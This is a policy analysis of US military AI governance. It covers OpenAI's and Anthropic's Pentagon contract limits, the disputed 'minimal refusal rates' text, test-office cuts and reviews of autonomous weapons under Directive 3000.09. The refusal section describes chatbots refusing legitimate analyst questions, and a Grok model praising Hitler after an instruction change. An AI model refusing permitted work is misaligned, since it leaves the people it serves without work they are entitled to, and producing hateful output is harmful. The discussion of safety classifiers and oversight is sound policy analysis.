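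Hegseth left the five principles formally in place but was willing to lose a supplier over two contract terms, even though he said its model had "exquisite capabilities". The obvious explanation is that he thought the contract terms, unlike the principles, could restrict him. He may also have cared more about who decides how the model is used than about the two uses at issue. OpenAI later wrote that the department considered one of them, mass domestic surveillance, illegal and had no plans for it.

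### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI's post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are close to the limits the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. OpenAI also published what it called the relevant contract language, and added to it on 2 March after public criticism.

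| Subject | What the clause provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, in line with operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Which protocols these are |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Any case where no such rule exists |
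| High-stakes decisions | The system will not take decisions that need a person's approval under the same authorities | Which decisions those are, now and later |
| Testing | Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment | Who judges whether the tests were good enough |
| Private information | Intelligence work must comply with named laws, an executive order and Pentagon directives; no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans | Large-scale monitoring that has some constraints |
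| Policing | No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | Everything the law already permits |
| Surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies | Americans' data that the military sweeps up incidentally |

Most of these clauses restate duties the Pentagon already had. Restating a duty in a contract can be useful, because violating the policy then also breaches the contract and gives the supplier a right to complain. Whether these clauses have that effect depends on their exact wording.

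The clause on autonomous weapons applies only if some rule "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, and the Pentagon could argue that a commander exercises it by setting a weapon's limits in advance. On that reading, the clause might never apply to a weapon the department had approved. OpenAI says that running its models only in the cloud, and not on the weapon itself, rules out fully autonomous weapons. A drone that has lost its data link could not use such a model, but it is less clear why a drone with a working link could not take instructions from a model in a data centre.

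The testing clause is the best candidate for an enforceable duty. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, and describes a checkable requirement for rigorous verification, validation and testing in realistic environments before deployment. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the old standard would still apply to its models if a new Pentagon directive dropped the requirement. The date in the clause supports this reading. The Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's internal rules, but a waiver would not release the Pentagon from a contractual promise.

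But the published language does not state that the old rules stay fixed. "Applicable law" and "Department policy requires" would more naturally mean whatever law and policy apply on the day of use. If so, the Pentagon could loosen the limit on autonomous weapons by changing its own policy, without asking OpenAI. The testing clause could also just describe the directive, in which case its requirements would change when the directive did.

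Even on the most generous reading, the limits give only one of the five principles much more force. The testing clause would make most of the "reliable" principle a contractual duty for some systems. The directive also requires certain weapons to be consistent with all five principles, but the clause mentions only testing. The clause would not open an OpenAI model's training data to audit. If the Army used the model to summarise the drone classifier's labels for strike planners, the limit on autonomous weapons would not apply as long as a person ordered each strike.

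The surveillance clauses are longer but have similar gaps. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one of the laws the contract cites. He also worries about the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the March additions. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained data on nearly a million Americans without targeting any of them. The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching it afterwards.

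OpenAI secured one limit that goes beyond existing law. The company says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque calls this restriction meaningful, but asks what would stop those agencies from having another part of the department run tasks for them. The affirmation does not appear in the contract wording OpenAI quoted.

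### Who interprets the terms, and what happens after a breach?

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the arrangement "regulation by contract". She explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the two companies' approaches differ mainly in who has the authority to interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce, while OpenAI accepted limits that refer to laws and policies, which the government interprets. In practice the Pentagon decides whether a use is lawful and goes ahead, and the supplier objects later, if it ever finds out.

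Remedies are weak even under a standard defence contract. A company that thinks the government has broken the terms normally has to keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. That law does not cover other transaction agreements, so a supplier under one has only the remedies it negotiated. When Tillipman wrote in March, OpenAI had not disclosed what kind of contract it had signed. Papers The Intercept later obtained show the February terms as an amendment to its July 2025 prototype deal. Tillipman says Anthropic's deal from the same month was an other transaction agreement, so OpenAI's probably is too.

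OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract. Tillipman objects that by then the use has already happened, and that termination also takes the technology away from every other user. Termination may not even be possible. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, officials would use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement.

A supplier also has little incentive to enforce its terms. OpenAI might detect more breaches than Anthropic could, but only OpenAI can penalise them, and its main penalty would be to end a deal worth up to $200 million. The people the limits are meant to protect, such as Americans whose location data the military buys, have no rights under the contract.

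Contract limits are even less reliable when suppliers use several layers of contracts. Claude, for example, reached classified networks through the software company Palantir. Tillipman notes that in such cases the developer's agreement with the government may not fully determine how units use the model, because a separate commercial contract governs part of the relationship.

If they work, technical safeguards could block a prohibited request before anyone acts on the answer, which these clauses can't do. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud behind a "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check how people use the models, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. Tillipman thinks these safeguards may be the most meaningful protection in the deal.

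She also identifies its main weakness, that nobody outside knows what happens if the stack blocks something lawful. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the stack. Two later events make OpenAI's position harder to maintain. Trump's June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval, and a classifier update that blocked a new category of requests might count as a material change. The September ruling treats a supplier's control over its model's behaviour as a possible security risk, whatever the motive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

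The contract papers might settle some of this, but the government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of the 27 February version. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. That comparison is not yet fair to the two companies, because the government had not released their agreements for classified networks.

### The disputed text on refusals

One released document suggests that the Pentagon wanted fewer technical limits. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that an amendment to OpenAI's agreement defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of the amendment that day.

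OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" was in the final agreement. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'", and that it had rejected the phrase in a draft from the department. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

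A government lawyer first confirmed that the text came from the signed contract, withdrew this hours later, and eventually said that the document was not the final version, promising the correct one without giving a date. The Intercept had reasons to doubt this last account. It had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The 27 February version has the same heading, with the text beneath it blacked out. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its journalism to train ChatGPT, which it disclosed in its articles.

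The denials may well be true, since drafts sometimes end up in the wrong file. But OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, so the document is good evidence of what the department wanted in early 2026, regardless of what the parties signed.

The term "minimal refusal" is weaker evidence that the department wanted an unsafe model. Khlaaf thinks it probably means little or no safeguards. But the department may have wanted a model that answers questions about weapons and disease that military analysts and public health officials have to ask and consumer chatbots refuse. A model that refuses legitimate work is also unreliable. A contract based on the 2020 principles could require few refusals on a list of tested tasks and firm refusal outside it. The released text gave no such list.

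### Should suppliers set the limits at all?

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If every supplier set its own rules, a unit using models from four suppliers would have to follow four sets of limits. A company's limits could also do harm. For instance, a ban on all targeting work might keep the military from using software that would spare civilians.

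Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court agreed that weighing such risks was the secretary's responsibility.

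Both sides agree on much of this. Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Khlaaf, who has little sympathy for the Pentagon's plans, also worries that corporations decide matters in warfare that are the duty of states.

But the argument works better against Anthropic's surveillance limit than against its limit on autonomous weapons. An aircraft maker that certifies a wing for a certain load is reporting what the wing can bear, not claiming a veto over the air force. A limit on autonomous weapons is similar if it is based on test results and the supplier lifts it when the model improves. The surveillance limit is based on a view of what the law ought to forbid, which Congress should decide.

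The democratic case also assumes that the public can find out what the government's limits are. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning on how buying commercial data complies with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has reviewed the practice. If so, "all lawful uses" means all uses that the department's lawyers consider lawful, and voters can't read the lawyers' reasoning.

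The argument also doesn't explain why the Pentagon left its own limits out. The five principles came from a department under an elected president, so writing them into a contract would not give any company a veto. For the "reliable" principle, for example, the contract could list approved uses, set the tests each must pass, and name an official who can add to the list. The commander would never have to ask the supplier for permission. Under an all-lawful-purposes clause, the department can still keep such a list internally, but the supplier can't require one.

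Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can amend it at any time. A statute would cover every supplier, including any that sets no limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want."

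## Have the principles changed how the US military tests AI?

OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing, so the clause is only as effective as the Pentagon's tests. The five principles have changed the written rules for those tests. In December 2024, the department's independent test office issued a binding manual that makes the principles part of operational testing. But the manual excludes language models, which the Pentagon has since rushed to adopt. Less than six months after the manual was issued, Secretary Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half.

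### What the law and good engineering already required

Congress created the test office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. Members of the armed services committees recalled this history in an August letter to Hegseth, which Senator Warren's office (2026) released. The director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. Federal law bars major weapon programmes from entering full production until they complete operational tests.

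These laws are much older than the principles and would apply without them. They were written for large weapons, so a drone classifier that cost a few million dollars would normally fall outside them. Congress came closer to requiring tests for AI when it required ethics frameworks in the fiscal 2026 defence act, but those frameworks are not yet tests that a system has to pass.

Ordinary engineering also explains a lot of AI testing. Without ethics principles, the Pentagon would still have kept its test images separate from its training images, tried to hack its classifier and measured the classifier's accuracy.

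### The manual of December 2024

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to every part of the department and to AI software as well as weapons. It requires testers who judge whether a system is effective and suitable to take account of all five principles, and it requires each programme's test strategy to "demonstrate alignment" with them in the context of the mission. Neither testing law nor engineering practice would have produced these requirements. The first cites Deputy Secretary Hicks's 2021 memo by its date, so the principles have clearly entered a binding rule.

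Elsewhere it is harder to separate the principles from good practice.

| Subject | Ordinary practice | What the manual adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Separate test images | An independent set that the developer never sees | How large the set must be |
| Bias | Overall accuracy | Bias is among the things that a test of the model "may include" | How large a gap between groups or terrains is too large |
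| Records | Version control for code | Data cards, model cards and a history of data and model versions | What to record for each release after the tests |
| Switching off | Emergency stops on vehicles and weapons | Testers must support tools such as "automated alert or disengage systems" | How fast and how often the switch must work |

The principles probably had no influence on the independent test set. They had more influence on the entries on bias and switching off, since the manual's glossary defines "equitable" and "governable" as properties of a system. Its definition of "equitable" is stricter than the 2020 original, in which the department promised "deliberate steps" to minimise bias. The manual describes a result, AI that is "fair" and operates "in an unbiased manner", and a tester could in theory find that a system has not achieved it.

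A tester would need a pass mark, and the manual doesn't give one. In both places where it requires work on the principles, it refers readers to the CDAO's voluntary toolkit "for specifics", so a binding duty depends on optional guidance for its content. The test office had planned to create metrics for the ethical aspects of AI. Alexander (2023) presented that plan in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* and warned that the services might field AI before anyone had defined adequate tests.

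The manual also narrows the gap in release records that Lugo and Davis found, because it requires test plans to show how data and models have changed between versions. Their list of principal documents omits the manual. Some of the gap remains, because a test plan covers the versions that testers received but not an update that the supplier installs a year later.

The CDAO's test guidance is advisory. In May 2024 it published four frameworks covering the model by itself, its integration with other systems, the people who use it, and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). In February 2025 the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

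### Turning "governable" into a number

A programme office can set a pass mark itself. The manual tells testers to assess whether users can "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour, which suggests testing the whole team, not just the off switch. For the drone classifier, the office might require that, when the software starts to mislabel vehicles, an analyst notices and switches it off within two minutes at least 95% of the time. These figures are invented, but this way of setting a pass mark is standard.

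Testers would run a realistic shift and introduce a fault without warning, such as software that starts to label every truck as a tank. Each trial is a success or a failure. A few successes prove little, because a team that succeeds only 80% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of getting through five trials without a failure (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the testers want 90% confidence and accept no failures, they need enough trials, *n*, to satisfy

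0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.10

which gives *n* = 45. A team that really met the standard only 95% of the time would have less than a 10% chance of 45 successes in a row. If the office wants to allow one failure, it needs 77 trials.

Running 45 trials at ten a day would take about a week. The faults have to vary and the analysts mustn't know when one is coming, or the later trials will measure the effect of practice. A subtle fault would be much harder to notice than an obvious one, such as a queue full of tanks, so the result applies only to the kinds of fault the testers thought of.

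Unlike "the ability to disengage or deactivate", this requirement is specific enough that a supplier can price it, a tester can fail software that doesn't meet it, and an auditor can look for the 45 results. Accuracy is a poor substitute for it. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct classifications, so if 50 of 1,000 vehicles in a test are tanks, software that never labels anything as a tank is 95% accurate. The manual therefore also requires precision (the share of "tank" labels that are right) and recall (the share of tanks that the software finds), but none of the three measures whether anyone can stop the software when it goes wrong.

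There seems to be no public test report that evaluates a named system against the five principles. Outsiders now have fewer reports to check, because by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter that Senator Warren's office released.

### The medical chatbots

The best-documented test of anything like the "equitable" principle involved language models for military medicine. The CDAO ran it with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The test was closer to a real use than the CDAO's earlier bias bounty, which invited the public to look for unknown risks in language models between 29 January and 27 February 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty* (2024).

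DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that more than 200 volunteers took part in the pilot, including clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the services. They tested three popular models, whose names the organisers concealed, on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice for fictional patients. They recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, and a Pentagon spokesperson said some of the biases related to demographics.

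That adds to ordinary testing. An accuracy score would not show, for example, that a chatbot treats chest pain as less serious in women, unless somebody thought to compare its answers for women and men. The clinicians were also the kind of people who would use the software, as in a good operational test. In statements to DefenseScoop, officials described the exercise as "AI assurance" and did not mention the five principles, so the link to the 2020 text is plausible but indirect.

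The headline figure, which comes to about four findings per participant, is hard to interpret because the Pentagon did not publish how many attempts participants made, how serious the problems were or how the three models compared. The number of problems found also depends on how carefully and how long people test, so a good model could easily have more recorded problems than a bad one.

Officials planned to build benchmark data sets from the results for evaluating future suppliers, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. A benchmark could have a lasting effect if buyers had to use it. There seems to be no public sign that the exercise led the Pentagon to reject or change a chatbot. Officials also promised to follow the risk management practices in President Biden's national security memorandum if they fielded either use and the rules covered it. President Trump later rescinded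 the memorandum.

### Fewer people to check the tests

Hegseth ordered the reorganisation of the test office on 27 May 2025. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The congressional letter gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 such posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By GAO's count, the department had restored some of the posts within eight months but still had only about half the original number.

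The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors, not only the staff cut. Oversight of fast-track programmes was especially limited. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, yet only 15 of roughly 110 were on its list in February 2026. GAO was also concerned that the services might be using fast-track routes to avoid operational testing. The remaining staff took on programmes in unfamiliar fields. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

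None of these figures is specific to AI, and nobody has published how many of the 92 programmes taken off the list used it. The manual still applies to those programmes, and each service has its own agency to run the tests. But the programmes no longer have a reviewer who is independent of the service that wants the system. The rules putting the principles into practice had just become specific enough to breach, and losing that reviewer makes it less likely that someone will detect a breach.

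The Pentagon justified the cuts by arguing that much of this work was duplication. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. He put the saving at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The argument has some merit, since the services plan and run their own tests, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Some older test rules also suit AI badly. CNAS (2025), for instance, recommended adapting test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test endangers fewer people when the vehicle has no crew.

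But an assessment from outside the programme is redundant only if the programme's own assessment is reliable, and the department has not shown that it is. According to the congressional letter, the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026. Congress responded to the cuts in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The return of 15 posts by January also suggests that 30 was too few.

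The offices that would supply the ethical content of tests are also understaffed. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose work includes test and evaluation, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO's October audit, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). One of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan as unfinished.

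The same audit described practical obstacles to testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that it had no responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. Without that information, an Air Force tester can't complete the data card that the manual requires. EconoTimes reported that four of the ten organisations had not identified operational risks for the system they described. The survey was in the summer of 2025, so some may have done so since.

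Other audits point to weak links between testers and buyers. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including that testers should have a say in a programme's acquisition strategy. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven but had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026, according to the congressional letter. Pentagon officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on testing, because no policy required it. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) examined governance and buying, not test results. It made two recommendations, and the CDAO had already met one and agreed to address the other.

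### Vetting the models behind the July 2025 awards

The manual excludes generative AI because in December 2024 the test office considered its procedures for such systems immature. It promised an update once those procedures had matured. Seven months later, the Pentagon signed its agreements for generative models with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A DefenseScoop reporter asked the CDAO what it had done beforehand to establish that the models could be trusted (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). An official replied that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to answer follow-up questions.

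This doesn't prove that nobody tested the models. A prototype agreement exists partly to find out whether a product works, and testing after the award is normal. But in February 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI for a year to produce a framework for testing language models, including special evaluation sets for military uses (DefenseScoop, 2024). By July 2025 it should have had something to apply to the four companies' products, so its failure to mention any test is surprising.

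General Shanahan was puzzled too. He thought the CDAO could simply have said it would work with the companies on testing, and called the answer "a missed opportunity". He also wanted to know whether the companies had shared their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because access to them would let the government examine much more. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and pointed to its own "rigorous safety testing" and an international certificate for managing AI.

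Heidy Khlaaf went further. She accepted that some experimental contracts need no prior testing, but not contracts for "critical national security challenges", and thought the models would probably fall short of normal defence thresholds. She pointed to an episode that summer in which xAI's model Grok praised Hitler after the company changed the model's standing instructions. Even a thorough test before the award would have missed this problem, because a test covers the model only as it is that day, and the supplier can later change its behaviour with a few new sentences. For language models, meeting the "reliable" principle therefore depends on repeating tests after each update, which is hard for a department that also wants each new model within 30 days.

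CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a version of the responsible AI toolkit for generative models two days after the manual took effect. The June 2026 presidential memorandum called for standard test methods by early October and required the Pentagon to work on them through the director of the National Security Agency. Methods developed through a security agency may be better at testing for vulnerability to hacking than for bias. The memorandum defined "reliability" as performance "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which a tester could use once someone had specified the requirement and the conditions. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

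### Is fast fielding a test?

Hegseth's alternative, learning from early use, has a stronger case than critics sometimes acknowledge. Operational testing is supposed to involve real users in realistic conditions, which early use provides. If a model's maker will replace it in three months, laboratory test results may be out of date before anyone reads them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who are critical of the strategy, agree in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that testing a system once and then deploying it for years makes no sense for generative models.

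Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has added models without a matching increase in the staff and facilities needed to evaluate them. On 1 May it went from one authorised supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight. They also argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators stop using a model if nobody can tell them when it fails. The strategy's main projects were due to hold their first demonstrations in July, in conditions close to real operations, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the deadline and had released nothing on the projects' status by mid-August.

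Using a system tests it only if someone collects results that could show it performs badly. The unit could field the drone classifier straight away and have analysts watch a random 2% of the footage without its help. If they find 200 military trucks over a month and the software found 170 of the same ones, its recall is 85%. If the unit had agreed beforehand to withdraw software with recall below 90%, the unit would now have to withdraw it. The manual already requires roughly this kind of monitoring plan for the AI it covers. For language models, analysts could check a random sample of answers against the original documents.

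Shanahan made a similar distinction. He was happy for staff to experiment with the models, but said that for operational use "you've got to have a level of confidence" that they are safe, and that some of that confidence has to come from the government's own tests. A Barrier Removal Board waiver that replaced a six-month trial with a monitored month in the field might be an improvement, as long as somebody kept the 2% sample.

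## Have the principles stopped, delayed or altered a US fielding decision?

For most US military AI, a commander or programme office decides whether to field a system, often without a required check against the principles. Directive 3000.09 is the main exception. Before the Pentagon develops or fields certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must confirm that the weapon is consistent with the principles, and any of them can refuse. If the principles have ever stopped a weapon, they probably did so in one of these reviews. But the Pentagon does not disclose the results, and the review does not cover the kind of targeting software the military has reportedly used in recent operations.

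### Which weapons need a senior review

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the directive in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Neither version bans autonomous weapons, though some news reports have said otherwise. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

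The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone that attacks four tanks marked by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous. If it instead searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds, it is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can call it off.

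Four types of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

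The exemption for crewed vehicles has a clear purpose, since a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser, because the attack does not have to be sudden or overwhelming. As the military buys more drones, more weapons could qualify for it.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. But it defines fielding to include any operational use of a prototype, so a company that supplies armed drones under an other transaction agreement can't avoid the review by calling them prototypes. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

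### Who signs, and what they check

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. If they do not approve, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

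| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Stopping | The weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't keep to the intended time and area | Operators have clear steps for switching functions on and off |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of the risk to them | No separate check |
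| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both | Safeguards are in place, and someone will monitor changes in data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| 2020 principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

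The row on the principles is new since 2020. The 2023 text reproduces all five principles in full, so Secretary Hegseth's redefinition of "responsible AI" in January 2026 did not change what reviewers must check.

Most of the other rows would exist without the principles. The 2012 directive already included a senior review, and its checks on judgement, stopping and testing cover much of "responsible", "governable" and "reliable". If reviewers refused a drone because it mistook farm trucks for military ones in snow, they could cite either the "equitable" principle or the testing check. A refusal would therefore be good evidence that the directive affects fielding decisions, but much weaker evidence that the principles do.

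Reviewers also lack a precise test for whether a weapon is consistent with the principles. The directive told the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. Almost two years later, the Pentagon's test manual still left the details to a voluntary toolkit. Weapons must also be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which was still unfinished in April 2026.

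A programme can miss the review in two ways. First, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver in "cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define. It also sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. Second, a programme can conclude that its weapon is exempt. Acquisition rules are supposed to make it record its reasons before development and again before fielding, but a working group of officials from across the department advises on borderline cases only when asked. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs a review.

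Emil Michael has a role in both routes. As Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, he is one of the three officials who review weapons before development, and he can request a waiver. He also runs the Barrier Removal Board, which could in theory waive the senior review itself. He is therefore responsible both for checking weapons and for removing checks that slow AI down, though he may well keep the two roles apart.

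### What is known about the reviews

For more than six years, no weapon seems to have gone through the Senior Review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) points out that either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria for review, or officials had waived the requirement for any that did.

Since then the department has disclosed very little. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Vincent (2023) reports that an official said in August that the process had started, but that in October the department declined to discuss any particular system or say more about those under review. By then it had announced Replicator, a drive to field thousands of cheap drones quickly, which Bajak (2023) expected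 to force decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. As of March 2026, senior officials had still not confirmed whether the United States had such weapons or was developing them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

There seems to be no public count of approvals, refusals or waivers. The Pentagon has good reason to hide the details of new weapons, but it could publish yearly totals without naming them. Outsiders would learn more from a figure such as one refusal in ten reviews than from any of its statements about the principles, and the figure would be of little use to an enemy.

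Congress has arranged to learn more than the public. Three recent defence acts require the Secretary to send its defence committees:

- notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with the reasons (fiscal 2024);
- a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029 (fiscal 2025);
- notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last (fiscal 2026).

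AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the notice of a waiver to be unclassified but allows a classified annex. These laws raise p in the compliance condition, the chance that someone detects a breach, because members of Congress can now ask why a need was urgent. They set no penalty, but Congress can cut a programme's budget.

The duty to report waivers may have a gap, because it applies to waivers "under" Directive 3000.09 or its successor. If the Barrier Removal Board used its own authority to lift the review, Pentagon lawyers could argue that this was a different kind of waiver and did not have to be reported to Congress. Congress could reply that the effect is the same. There is no public sign that the board has tried this.

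### The rewrite and the Senate's alternative

The review may soon change. President Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive, and there seems to be no public report that he has. He has to notify Congress of a change but not the public, so he could have updated it without outsiders knowing. The White House wants the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and wants it reviewed every year. It also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, which could affect autonomous weapons in ways that outsiders can't see.

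Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that month, worried that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect them if the update sped up fielding, shortened tests or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. This is a practical argument for the review, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may hit its own side. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how a "relatively obscure" document had become central to the debate over military AI.

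The Senate Armed Services Committee would put the review into law, where neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a new directive could override it. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June, would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe and a record of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a Democratic bill.

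The record of target choices would improve traceability more than anything in the current directive, which calls for auditable data sources but doesn't explicitly require a log of each attack. However, the draft also encourages the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not an attempt to slow the Pentagon down. It relies on the operational test office to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

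### Three decisions that changed

Some changes to fielding decisions become public despite the secrecy about the reviews. Three public cases show how hard it is to attribute such a change to the principles.

The earliest case is ATLAS, a US Army project to help ground vehicle crews find and engage targets faster. In early 2019, after news stories about AI-powered "killing machines", the Army revised its notice to industry to state that the work remained subject to Directive 3000.09. The directive mattered enough for officials to cite it under pressure. But the revision came a year before the principles were adopted, and a change to the project's description is not evidence that the Army changed the weapon.

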